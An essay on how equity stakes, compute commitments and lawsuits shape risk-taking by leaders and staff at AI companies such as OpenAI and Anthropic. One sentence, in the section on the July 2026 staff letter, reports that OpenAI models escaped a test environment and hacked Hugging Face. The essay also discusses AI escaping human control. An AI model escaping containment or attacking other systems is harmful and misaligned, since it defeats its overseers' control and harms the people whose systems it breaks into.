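Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. Musk alleged that Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had betrayed the mission of OpenAI, which began as a charity.

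Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he hadn't donated most of the money to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and questioned him about a line from his 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes other entries from the same months. Brockman worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and later wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions".

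Brockman's private notes are better evidence of his motives than public statements, since he wasn't trying to persuade anyone. They suggest that he wanted both wealth and independence. But the other side in a lawsuit chose which lines to emphasize, and the notes describe what he thought nine years ago, when he had far less money.

The journal also suggests a way to think about his position now. Someone who wants only $1 billion, and whose only asset is $30 billion of shares, would still have enough if the company lost 96% of its value, but not if it collapsed completely. Selling $1 billion of shares would remove that reason for caution, as the smaller sale might for Anthropic's founders. The amount a leader has safely taken out is therefore a better guide to their incentives than the size of their stake.

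Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, which funds startups (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true". He called the job the most interesting and impactful in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark.

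An executive who holds no equity doesn't share in the financial gain from a successful gamble or the loss from a failed one. When the interviewer asked what would happen if OpenAI went public and its share price fell because it missed its profit targets, Altman answered, "Then it falls." That is easier to say for someone who doesn't own the shares. It is also a reasonable answer from the head of a company controlled by a nonprofit, since he had just said that the mission would come before returns.

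Altman stands to lose mainly his job and his place in history. He has reason to avoid any gamble that could close the company if he wants to keep the job, but if he wants OpenAI to be the company that changes the world, he may prefer a risky plan that could put it ahead of its rivals to a safe one that leaves it third. His remarks fit either motive. Altman now thinks it was a mistake not to take equity, and called its absence a "big trust-destroying thing". It might destroy trust partly because outsiders roughly know what a large shareholder wants, but have to guess what someone without shares is trying to achieve.

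### When AI is only part of the company

Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns Musk's AI company, xAI) all have large businesses besides their AI models, so they would probably survive if the models failed. Their leaders would still lose money, but the loss would be limited unless the company had spent more on AI than its other businesses could pay for.

Suppose AI accounts for a fifth of a company's value, and its leader has logarithmic utility and no wealth except shares in the company. The leader would accept an even chance of making the AI division worthless if success multiplied the division's value by about 2.25, which is close to what diversified shareholders would want. Someone with the same attitude to risk and all their wealth in a company that only did AI would never accept an even chance of losing it all. The leader of a large, varied company can therefore be bolder about AI's commercial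 risks.

Legal liability could have the opposite effect. If an AI system caused a disaster, the victims could claim against the whole company, including its profitable older businesses, so Google would have much more to lose than a startup with little money.

Some of these companies also profit from their rivals. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it and sells it computing power. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic. Executives at both companies therefore have some protection if Claude beats their own models, though they also lose if Anthropic can't pay its bills.

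### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

Training and running AI models takes huge amounts of computing power, and Anthropic has to arrange most of it years ahead. Reports on its October filing gave very different totals for what it had agreed to spend, because the company left the overall figure blank and reporters added up different parts.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion of leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $125 billion to $150 billion to that figure for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported at least $475 billion of purchases from cloud providers, and a total of up to $750 billion including chip leases.

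On November 2, Anthropic reported its own total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). An update on November 10 raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These later totals are more reliable. The $417 billion of leases and the $475 billion of cloud purchases add up to $892 billion, which suggests that each of the lower totals left out a large part of either the leases or the purchases.

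The company doesn't have to pay all of this soon. The table divides the latest total by period.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | about $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | about $30bn |

Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. So the first year's commitments are slightly larger than its current revenue, and those for the following three years average about 1.7 times as much. Revenue has grown from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, but Anthropic expects growth to slow.

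Anthropic looks unlikely to run out of money suddenly. Mowshowitz put its cash at about $131 billion in October, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private share sale. Together these sums would cover its commitments for about two and a half years even with no revenue, provided it had no other costs. A slower failure is easier to imagine, in which demand stops growing around 2028 while the bills keep rising.

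How much of the spending Anthropic could avoid in that case depends on its contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as they deliver it. Either side can cancel a SpaceX contract worth $1.25 billion a month with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could therefore leave that contract by paying about $3.75 billion for the 90 days, but SpaceX could also cancel and take the capacity away.

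Customers are much less committed. Kahn reports that in June they had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future services, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

Ordering too little compute is also dangerous. Amodei said in December 2025 that a shortage could send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth outcome near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is fairly cautious if his forecasts are accurate. But he said this before Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts, and an overconfident leader can misjudge how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be.

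Because it was short of compute, Anthropic spent $5 billion from July to September on capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long contracts. This was one of the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million. Another was a $2 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit.

The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is less worrying than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, it arose because Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period.

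Fixed commitments have some of the effects of debt, so leaders with large stakes might take big risks in the hope of recovery if the business became worth less than it owed. Anthropic was far from that point in November 2026, when its shares were worth over $1 trillion. Even bankruptcy might not close the company, because creditors could keep it running. The founders would then lose their shares and probably their control.

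### Courts, governments and markets

Lawsuits over money have been manageable so far. In August 2026, Anthropic paid the first $450 million of a settlement in the *Bartz* class action, in which authors had sued over its use of their books. The payment was about 0.3% of the cash Mowshowitz reported. A case that stopped Anthropic from building better models would be more serious. EconoTimes lists a suit in which California nonprofits ask a court to bar several AI developers from developing or releasing more capable systems.

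A lawsuit can also threaten leaders without threatening the company. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure and direct more than $130 billion in damages to its nonprofit arm. Altman and Brockman would have lost a great deal from such a ruling, but OpenAI could have kept its technology and staff. Altman was still running the company when he gave his Vanity Fair interview in September 2026.

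A government can harm a company faster than most courts can act. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with the government. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A company can therefore defeat such a measure, but one that depends on rapid growth could lose many customers while it waits for a ruling.

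If the stock market fell, Anthropic would keep the money it has already raised, but raising more would be harder, and the fall could weaken several of its backers at the same time. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, has offered to finance some of that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google also offered financing. If investors lost confidence in AI generally, these companies might have less to lend when Anthropic most needed loans.

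Leaders get less blame when their rivals fail too, so a founder who worries mainly about reputation has less reason to guard against a general crash than against a mistake no rival has made.

### Does the fear of failure make a company safer?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why leaders who want their company to survive may not take good care to prevent its products from causing a disaster. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, uses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either by earning too little or by causing an accident and being unable to pay for the damage.

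If an accident is the greater danger, a company that wants to survive may spend more on safety than would be best for society. If poor earnings are the greater danger, it may spend too little, because spending on safety makes it more likely to run out of money. It may even spend less than a company that ignored its own survival.

Suppose an AI company has a 5% chance of failing commercially and a 1% chance of failing because its model causes a disaster. Delaying its next model for more tests would cut the risk of disaster to 0.5%, but customers would leave, raising the risk of commercial failure to 6%. The company's total risk of failure would rise from about 6% to about 6.5%, so a leader trying to keep the company alive would refuse to delay.

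If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage to other people, the delay would reduce their expected losses by $500 million. It would cost the owners only about $250 million in expectation. By refusing the delay out of loyalty to the company, the leader would therefore make people worse off overall. The same leader would accept the delay if it raised the risk of commercial failure only to 5.2%.

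In Kahn's account, the danger Anthropic describes most often is commercial. It has enormous bills, customers who can leave, and rivals who are also its suppliers. The model predicts too little care in this situation. But the prediction is strongest for a company in financial trouble, and Anthropic had over $100 billion in cash. The model also assumes that profits cluster around one likely result, while a company launching a major new product may do very well or fail. Trout notes that this complicates the prediction, though the basic point still holds.

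Safety can also help sales. Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, which harms people who aren't customers. A business that buys an AI system to do its accounts will care whether the system makes dangerous mistakes, so work on reliability could reduce both kinds of risk. The conflict is sharper for dangers that customers would hardly notice, such as a model that helps someone else build a weapon.

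Studies of other industries offer some support. Trout cites research by Rose on airlines and by Filer and Golbe on workplace injuries, which linked low profits to worse safety. But companies with low profits may be unable to afford precautions, so these studies don't show that the wish to survive caused the worse safety.

### Are AI leaders too focused on the short term?

Trout also lists managers' incentives and short-term profits among the problems that insurance might correct. Some hired executives may focus too much on the short term, but that doesn't describe Anthropic's founders well. They have kept nearly all their shares, and public shareholders can't vote them out. They have also made commitments that run to 2045 and accepted large charges for donations just before a listing, when higher profits might have impressed investors.

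The leaders of AI companies have strong reasons to want growth. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Paying high prices for short-term compute is also consistent with putting growth ahead of this quarter's profit. The pressure comes from long contracts and strong competitors, so making leaders wait longer to sell shares would not remove it.

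Altman said OpenAI was ready to increase its revenue more slowly than it could. That counts against the idea that he puts growth above everything else, but such a promise is easy to make in an interview. A decision to give up profit would be better evidence, such as delaying a profitable model because of a safety concern while a rival released its own. There are too few leading AI companies to test statistically whether leaders' shareholdings affect such decisions, and the leaders also differ in many other ways.

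### Risks that fall on other people

Some of those who would lose from Anthropic's failure agreed to take the risk. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. Broadcom can examine Anthropic's finances and charge for the guarantee. If Anthropic stopped paying, its founders would not have to cover Broadcom's losses with their own money.

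People who never dealt with the company have no such contract. A disaster could hurt them far more than it hurt Anthropic, which can lose no more than it owns. It could also harm them without threatening the company, if nobody could prove who was responsible. A founder's $20 billion of unsold shares gives them good reason to avoid disasters that would ruin Anthropic, but much less reason to prevent harm the company would survive.

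The company's survival may even depend on taking risks with other people's safety. Anthropic's plans rely on using AI to speed up AI research, and by Mowshowitz's reading, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Yet Anthropic warned in its November 2 filing that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven progress at which its safety policy calls for further precautions. If its founders thought only of the company, they would have reason to keep going as fast as the policy allowed. Concern for outsiders might make them want to slow down, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic doesn't intend to do so alone, because it thinks slowing down would work only if the whole industry did it.

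## Does equity make AI company staff more willing to accept risk?

A slowdown would cost Anthropic's employees money too, because AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in equity. According to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of its shares when the company priced them at $83, an average of $44 million each. Most employees probably have much less, since at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. If the total also includes the seven founders, who own about $140 billion, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

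Some of these employees test whether a new model is dangerous, and their advice can affect whether the company releases it. Others could restrain the company by refusing to work on something or by leaving.

### How staff are paid and what they have sold

AI companies mostly grant equity as stock options or restricted stock, which is a share, or the promise of one, that an employee can't sell until certain conditions are met. Employees who resign normally lose whatever hasn't vested. Early employees' options now have exercise prices far below the current share price, so they gain and lose value almost like ordinary shares, as restricted stock does. Staff pay therefore has little convexity, except for new hires whose options have an exercise price equal to the current share price.

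Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and staff may owe tax on them before they can raise the cash to pay it (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). Companies ease this pressure with tender offers. Clark reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was planning one of the largest (*OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). OpenAI later raised the limit on the sale to $10.3 billion and opened it to people who had held their shares for more than two years (Particle.news, *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*).

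That October, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. Of these, 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026; the valuation in the title is a later one). The other sellers averaged roughly $8 million.

In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. That valuation includes $122 billion that investors put in that March (李, *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese news report). Without that money, the company was worth $730 billion, so employees who had waited since October got up to 46% more per share.

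Anthropic has held fewer sales. It first bought shares back from staff in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described plans for another sale that February. Some employees reportedly kept their shares to wait for a listing. The listing in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, though part of the increase was new investors' money. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

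According to Wilson, early employees and investors at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, of which more than $9 billion went to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's August purchase brings the total to about $21 billion, not counting any shares Anthropic's staff sold after the listing.

### Danger to the company and danger to everyone else

Suppose an Anthropic employee has logarithmic utility, $10 million in shares and $500,000 in other assets. The employee would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of ruining the company only if success would multiply the company's value by a large enough factor. Ignoring tax, the table shows how selling shares changes that factor and the amount the employee would lose if a delay for safety reasons cut the share price by 5%.

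| Shares sold | Success must multiply the company's value by | Employee's loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | $500,000 |
| 10% | 8 | $450,000 |
| 45% | 3.1 | $275,000 |

Employees who sell their shares have less reason to protect the company, but they also lose less by raising an alarm that hurts the share price. Whether equity makes staff more willing to accept risk therefore depends on who bears the risk. Employees with large holdings have a reason to avoid anything that could ruin the company, but also a reason to tolerate dangers to other people if avoiding them would be expensive.

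Suppose the employee who has sold nothing is testing a new model, and releasing it now carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would halve the share price. The disaster would cost the employee $5 million, so a 2% chance of it would cost $100,000 on average, while recommending the delay would cost $500,000. Someone who cared only about the average value of their shares would recommend the release unless the chance of disaster was above 10%. Harm to outsiders counts in this calculation only if it lowers the share price. Ordinary shares are enough to create this conflict, so replacing employees' options with shares wouldn't remove it.

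Equity can also affect who applies for the job. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, which may be getting harder. In an article about Anthropic's concerns before the listing, Fortune (2026) quoted Aline Lerner, founder of an interview-coaching company, as saying that spending a few thousand dollars on preparation made sense if it raised your salary by $200,000.

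### The revolt of November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left the board.

OpenAI employees had a lot of money at stake because the company had been arranging a sale of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy staff shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A holding worth $1 million at the old valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the new one, but might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

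Employees could have had other reasons to sign the letter threatening to leave. Many may have trusted Altman, or resented a board that gave them little explanation. Some may have thought that OpenAI's mission would fail if the company did. Signing also became easier as more colleagues signed, and Microsoft's offer made leaving less frightening. According to the chapter, skilled AI developers could easily find work, so fear of unemployment is a weaker explanation than it would be at most companies.

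When staff signed would be better evidence than whether they signed, because so few people refused. If new hires with no vested shares signed as quickly as longer-serving colleagues on the same teams, the share sale probably wasn't the main reason. If people with millions to sell signed much sooner, the financial explanation would be more convincing, though long-serving staff might also have been more loyal to Altman. No one has published such a comparison.

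The chapter describes its own account as speculative. It builds on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", the way public companies lose their social aims. In their theory, a buyer offers to take over a responsible company and make it more profitable by behaving worse. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Managers who want to keep control then adopt the profitable behavior themselves.

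OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their boards from shareholders. But according to the chapter, they also gave large stakes to employees and suppliers, who have more power than ordinary shareholders because they can withhold the skilled labor or computing power the companies need. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that they will push the companies towards profit.

This argument is more convincing about profit than about risk. According to the chapter, equity gave OpenAI's staff an appetite for risk similar to shareholders'. That may be true compared with employees who receive only a salary and gain little from success. But an employee with nearly all their wealth in OpenAI has more reason to fear its collapse than a diversified shareholder does. OpenAI also had reasons to seek profit unrelated to staff pay, since its founders had decided they couldn't compete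 without far more capital.

Anthropic's staff could put similar pressure on its board. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that carries no claim on profits but gives employees votes on certain limited matters. In a dispute with the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, employees might therefore be able to vote against them as well as threaten to leave.

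### Exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Altman said the company had never taken any back, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign even though he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

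Unlike a clawback, these agreements threatened people's equity because of what they might say. They could have silenced former employees who were worried about OpenAI's safety practices, making it harder for outsiders to learn about the dangers. They are weaker evidence about current staff, because some employees may not have known about the terms until they resigned.

Former employees might have stayed quiet for other reasons. They still had to protect confidential information, they may have wanted to work with former colleagues again, and some had no complaints. Exit agreements also often include a promise not to criticize the employer, so the terms don't prove that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger.

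One test is whether people spoke more freely after OpenAI released them from the promise, and whether those with the most equity changed the most. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. The timing fits the idea that the threat to their equity had kept people quiet. But the dispute over the agreements had also drawn attention to the subject, which may have prompted people who had never feared losing equity to speak.

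### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international way to deliberately pace AI development. The signatories worried that AI systems would speed up their own development until people could no longer understand or control them. By July 28, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included 533 staff from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

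The letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI seems to count against the idea that equity makes staff ignore danger, since nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic, where many had large holdings and a listing was approaching. But The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains that the letter asked for the option to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. Signing was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for employees than demanding that their own company stop.

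Equity might even explain why the staff preferred a joint slowdown. Suppose a year's delay would cut a company's value by 20% if it acted alone, because customers would move to rivals, but by only 5% if every company waited. An employee with $10 million of shares would lose $2 million in the first case and $500,000 in the second. But someone with no shares might also prefer the joint delay, since a company that stopped alone might leave the dangerous work to others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as the reason no company felt able to slow down alone.

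The AI Daily Brief lists critics' complaints that the letter was virtue signaling, that the companies wanted regulation that would favor them, and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the letter and thought its careful wording had helped it attract signatures. If so, the signatures show broad support for a mild request, but not how many people would support one that required them to give something up.

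Another explanation is that, shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack gave staff a new reason to worry, while their financial interest in rapid progress hadn't shrunk. No survey had recorded their views beforehand, so nobody can measure how much the attack changed those views.

Researchers could learn more by asking staff with different amounts of equity whether they would support a slowdown by their own company alone. If equity matters, support should fall as holdings grow, and fall more steeply than support for a joint slowdown with other companies. The survey would have to compare people in similar jobs, because safety researchers may be both more worried and better paid than salespeople.

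Resigning usually costs employees more than signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, left in September 2026, two months before the listing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Coxon urged other researchers to think twice about building a technology that could escape their control. Anyone who left then would normally have forfeited their unvested shares but kept the vested ones, so the cost depends on how many had vested. One departure is also weak evidence about the thousands who stayed.

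### Nobody has measured the effect

No study has measured whether equity changes safety judgments at AI companies. The three episodes can't show whether it does, because in each one people with a lot of equity also differed from others in loyalty, job or beliefs.

Hiring dates could provide a better comparison. Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in early 2026 and at $900 billion a few months later, so an equity award at the earlier price would have bought about 2.6 times as much of the company as one of the same dollar value at the later price. If two employees hired for similar work received these awards, the difference between their stakes would be largely luck. Researchers could then check whether the employee with the larger stake was less likely to report a problem or recommend a delay, but they would need internal records that companies don't normally share.

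The dates when Anthropic's staff can sell shares provide another test. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, in the newsletter *AI Agenda*, raised the possibility that the listing would prompt people to leave. An increase in departures alone wouldn't show that equity had been keeping critics quiet, because newly rich people also retire or start companies. But if employees raised more objections to risky releases after selling a large part of their shares, that would suggest that equity had discouraged them from objecting.

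An experiment would be easier. Evaluators could judge old safety tests, much as the Indian loan officers judged old loan applications. A randomly chosen group would receive a payment that fell whenever they recommended a delay. The sums would be tiny compared with the value of an employee's shares, but the experiment would at least show whether the incentive biased their judgment.

### Paying the people who evaluate risk in cash

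"Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity" (2024) argues that the people responsible for raising the alarm shouldn't lose large sums by doing so. A company's shares will probably fall if it stops building or releasing models, so an evaluator who owns shares has a conflict of interest that cash pay would remove. The proposal doesn't depend on first proving that equity biases evaluators.

One objection to replacing equity with cash is the cost, which depends on how many people the policy covers. Suppose a company gives 2,000 technical employees $600,000 of equity each per year. Replacing all of it with cash would cost $1.2 billion a year, while replacing it only for 50 evaluators would cost $30 million. A startup with little revenue might struggle to pay even $30 million, but Anthropic could easily afford it.

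Recruitment is a more serious difficulty, because if evaluators earned less than researchers who make models more powerful, some talented people would choose the better-paid work. Paying evaluators the cash value of a colleague's shares on the day of the award wouldn't fully solve this, since the shares might later be worth ten times as much. A company could offer extra cash to compensate evaluators for missing that possible gain, but nobody knows how much would be enough.

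The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. If it replaced equity with cash only for the people who run the tests, the executives and directors who decide what to do with the results would still have a conflict of interest. A strict boundary might also discourage researchers from moving into evaluation, since they would have to give up future equity.

An evaluator paid in cash can still buy shares in other companies. Someone who owned stock in a rival could profit by exaggerating the danger of their employer's model, and someone with shares in chipmakers might lose money if AI development slowed generally. Companies could restrict these investments, but evaluators would find it hard to avoid AI altogether because ordinary index funds hold many of the same companies. Companies would also have to deal with shares that evaluators already own, perhaps by requiring them to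 sell.

Some people think evaluators should keep their equity because a warning may persuade colleagues more if the person giving it stands to lose as much as they do. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should act on the evidence, regardless of what the warning cost the person who gave it. Outsiders may also put more trust in evaluators who have no financial reason to play down a danger. The two sides disagree partly about whether evaluators miss dangers more often than companies ignore their warnings.

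Others doubt that equity is the main source of bias. Evaluators also want to keep their jobs and the respect of their colleagues, and paying them in cash instead of equity would change neither motive. An employee paid in cash might also still hope that colleagues' shares will fund charities they both support. These are good reasons not to rely on cash pay alone, but a conflict of interest worth millions of dollars could still do harm. People can also be poor judges of what influences them, so an evaluator's sincere belief that money makes no difference isn't strong evidence that it doesn't.

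No leading AI company appears to have switched its safety staff's pay from equity to cash. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, but they elect directors and don't test models.

The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests keeping the equity and changing its terms. Employees would receive more shares after about three years if the company met safety goals, and fewer if accidents happened. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had come to prioritise profit might set easy goals, so the chapter suggests using an independent judge instead. It also discusses special debt that would become more expensive for the company, or turn into shares, if the company abandoned its mission. This could raise cash to pay staff and give existing shareholders a reason to defend the mission, but few investors may want to lend on those terms.

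Linking shares to safety works best for problems that show up quickly, such as a biased model. If a researcher's work contributes to a disaster in ten years, a three-year award will have paid out long before. Making staff wait longer would help, but according to the chapter, probably few people would take a job on those terms.

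## Would leaders accept a risk that could kill them too?

Executives can keep their money if their company fails, but not if they die. Some researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could escape human control and kill everyone. The people who build it would die too, so they seem to have as much reason as anyone to avoid that outcome, whatever their shares are worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect many readers to raise this objection, which they summarize as "If everyone dies, they die too" in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

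Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that leaders usually have to choose whether to add a little to a risk in return for a large personal benefit. The objection would be decisive if they instead had to choose between certain death and giving up a project. In one of Grace's examples, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity, and calling off the project would badly damage their career. They would go ahead unless they cared about humanity's future at least 100 times as much as about avoiding that damage.

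### The price of a small added risk

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million. At that rate, a person would pay $14,200 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.

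Suppose someone believes that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone if they take part and a 19.5% chance if they don't. Taking part would earn them $1 million, and the extra half a percentage point of risk is equivalent to losing $71,000. If they care only about themselves, they would refuse only if taking part added more than about seven percentage points to the risk.

At the same rate, this person would want $2.84 million to accept the whole 20% risk, and probably more, because people want more money per percentage point to accept a large risk than a small one. But staying out would remove only a fortieth of that risk.

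Suppose 40 people face the same choice, and together they create the whole risk by each adding half a point. Each gains $1 million but bears a cost of $2.84 million from the combined risk. All 40 would be better off if none took part, even if they cared about nobody else. Yet each gains by taking part, whatever the others do. The objection is therefore right about what the group should want, but it doesn't predict what any one member will do.

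Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI researcher who reasons that OpenAI would destroy the world without them, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it instead. They think this reasoning explains only part of what happens at AI companies, but Elon Musk has come close to giving it as his own. In June 2025, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized that it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

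The decision also affects everyone else. Half a percentage point of risk to eight billion people is 40 million deaths on average. At the American value per life, that costs $568 trillion, of which $71,000 falls on the person who decides. The most a leader can personally lose is their own life, whether they die in an accident that kills ten people or a catastrophe that kills eight billion.

### Who would turn the money down?

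The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions about the person and their rivals.

| Who decides | Cost to them of taking part | Accepts $1m? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who cares only about themselves | $71,000 | Yes |
| Someone who values four relatives' lives as highly as their own | $355,000 | Yes |
| Someone who values each stranger's life at three cents | about $1.3m | No |
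| A selfish person whose rivals would slow down too, cutting the risk by 10 points | $1.42m | No |
| A selfish person who spends 100 times as much as the average American | about $12.5m or more | No |

Concern for relatives isn't enough to change the decision, but valuing every stranger's life at more than three cents is. Most people would say they do, but they don't always act that way when the harm is uncertain and spread over billions of people. Grace notes that people rarely send much of their wealth to those who need it more.

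Governments don't seem to price such risks consistently either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, so a country could justify spending at least 1% of its income each year on reducing the danger from AI, even if it ignored future generations. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares this with U.S. spending on stopping asteroids, which implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Chevalier suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the expense to one another.

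The last row of the table is based on *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which explains why rich people should be less willing to gamble with their lives for money. They have more to enjoy if they live, and extra money improves their lives less. The $12.5 million figure assumes logarithmic utility. With a risk aversion of two, this person would not accept the extra half a point of risk for any amount of money.

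Money is therefore a poor explanation of why a billionaire would knowingly accept a serious risk of death. It better explains why employees would, if they aren't yet rich and their own work adds much less than half a point. A billionaire might still accept that risk for power or a place in history, which some AI leaders have said they want.

Leaders may also accept the risk because they believe a less careful company would otherwise take their place. If they are right, staying out could raise the risk, and even a selfless person would take part without being paid. The belief is hard to check, and it suits the people who hold it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI researchers now say China would otherwise build superintelligence first, but did not give that reason when OpenAI began.

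### The hope of a much longer life

AI might offer billionaires a longer life than they can buy today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without it, everyone now alive will eventually die, but it might find cures for disease and aging.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Someone who wanted to maximize their life expectancy would then accept any risk of immediate death below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the 40 they have now. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

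The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and models this reluctance separately.

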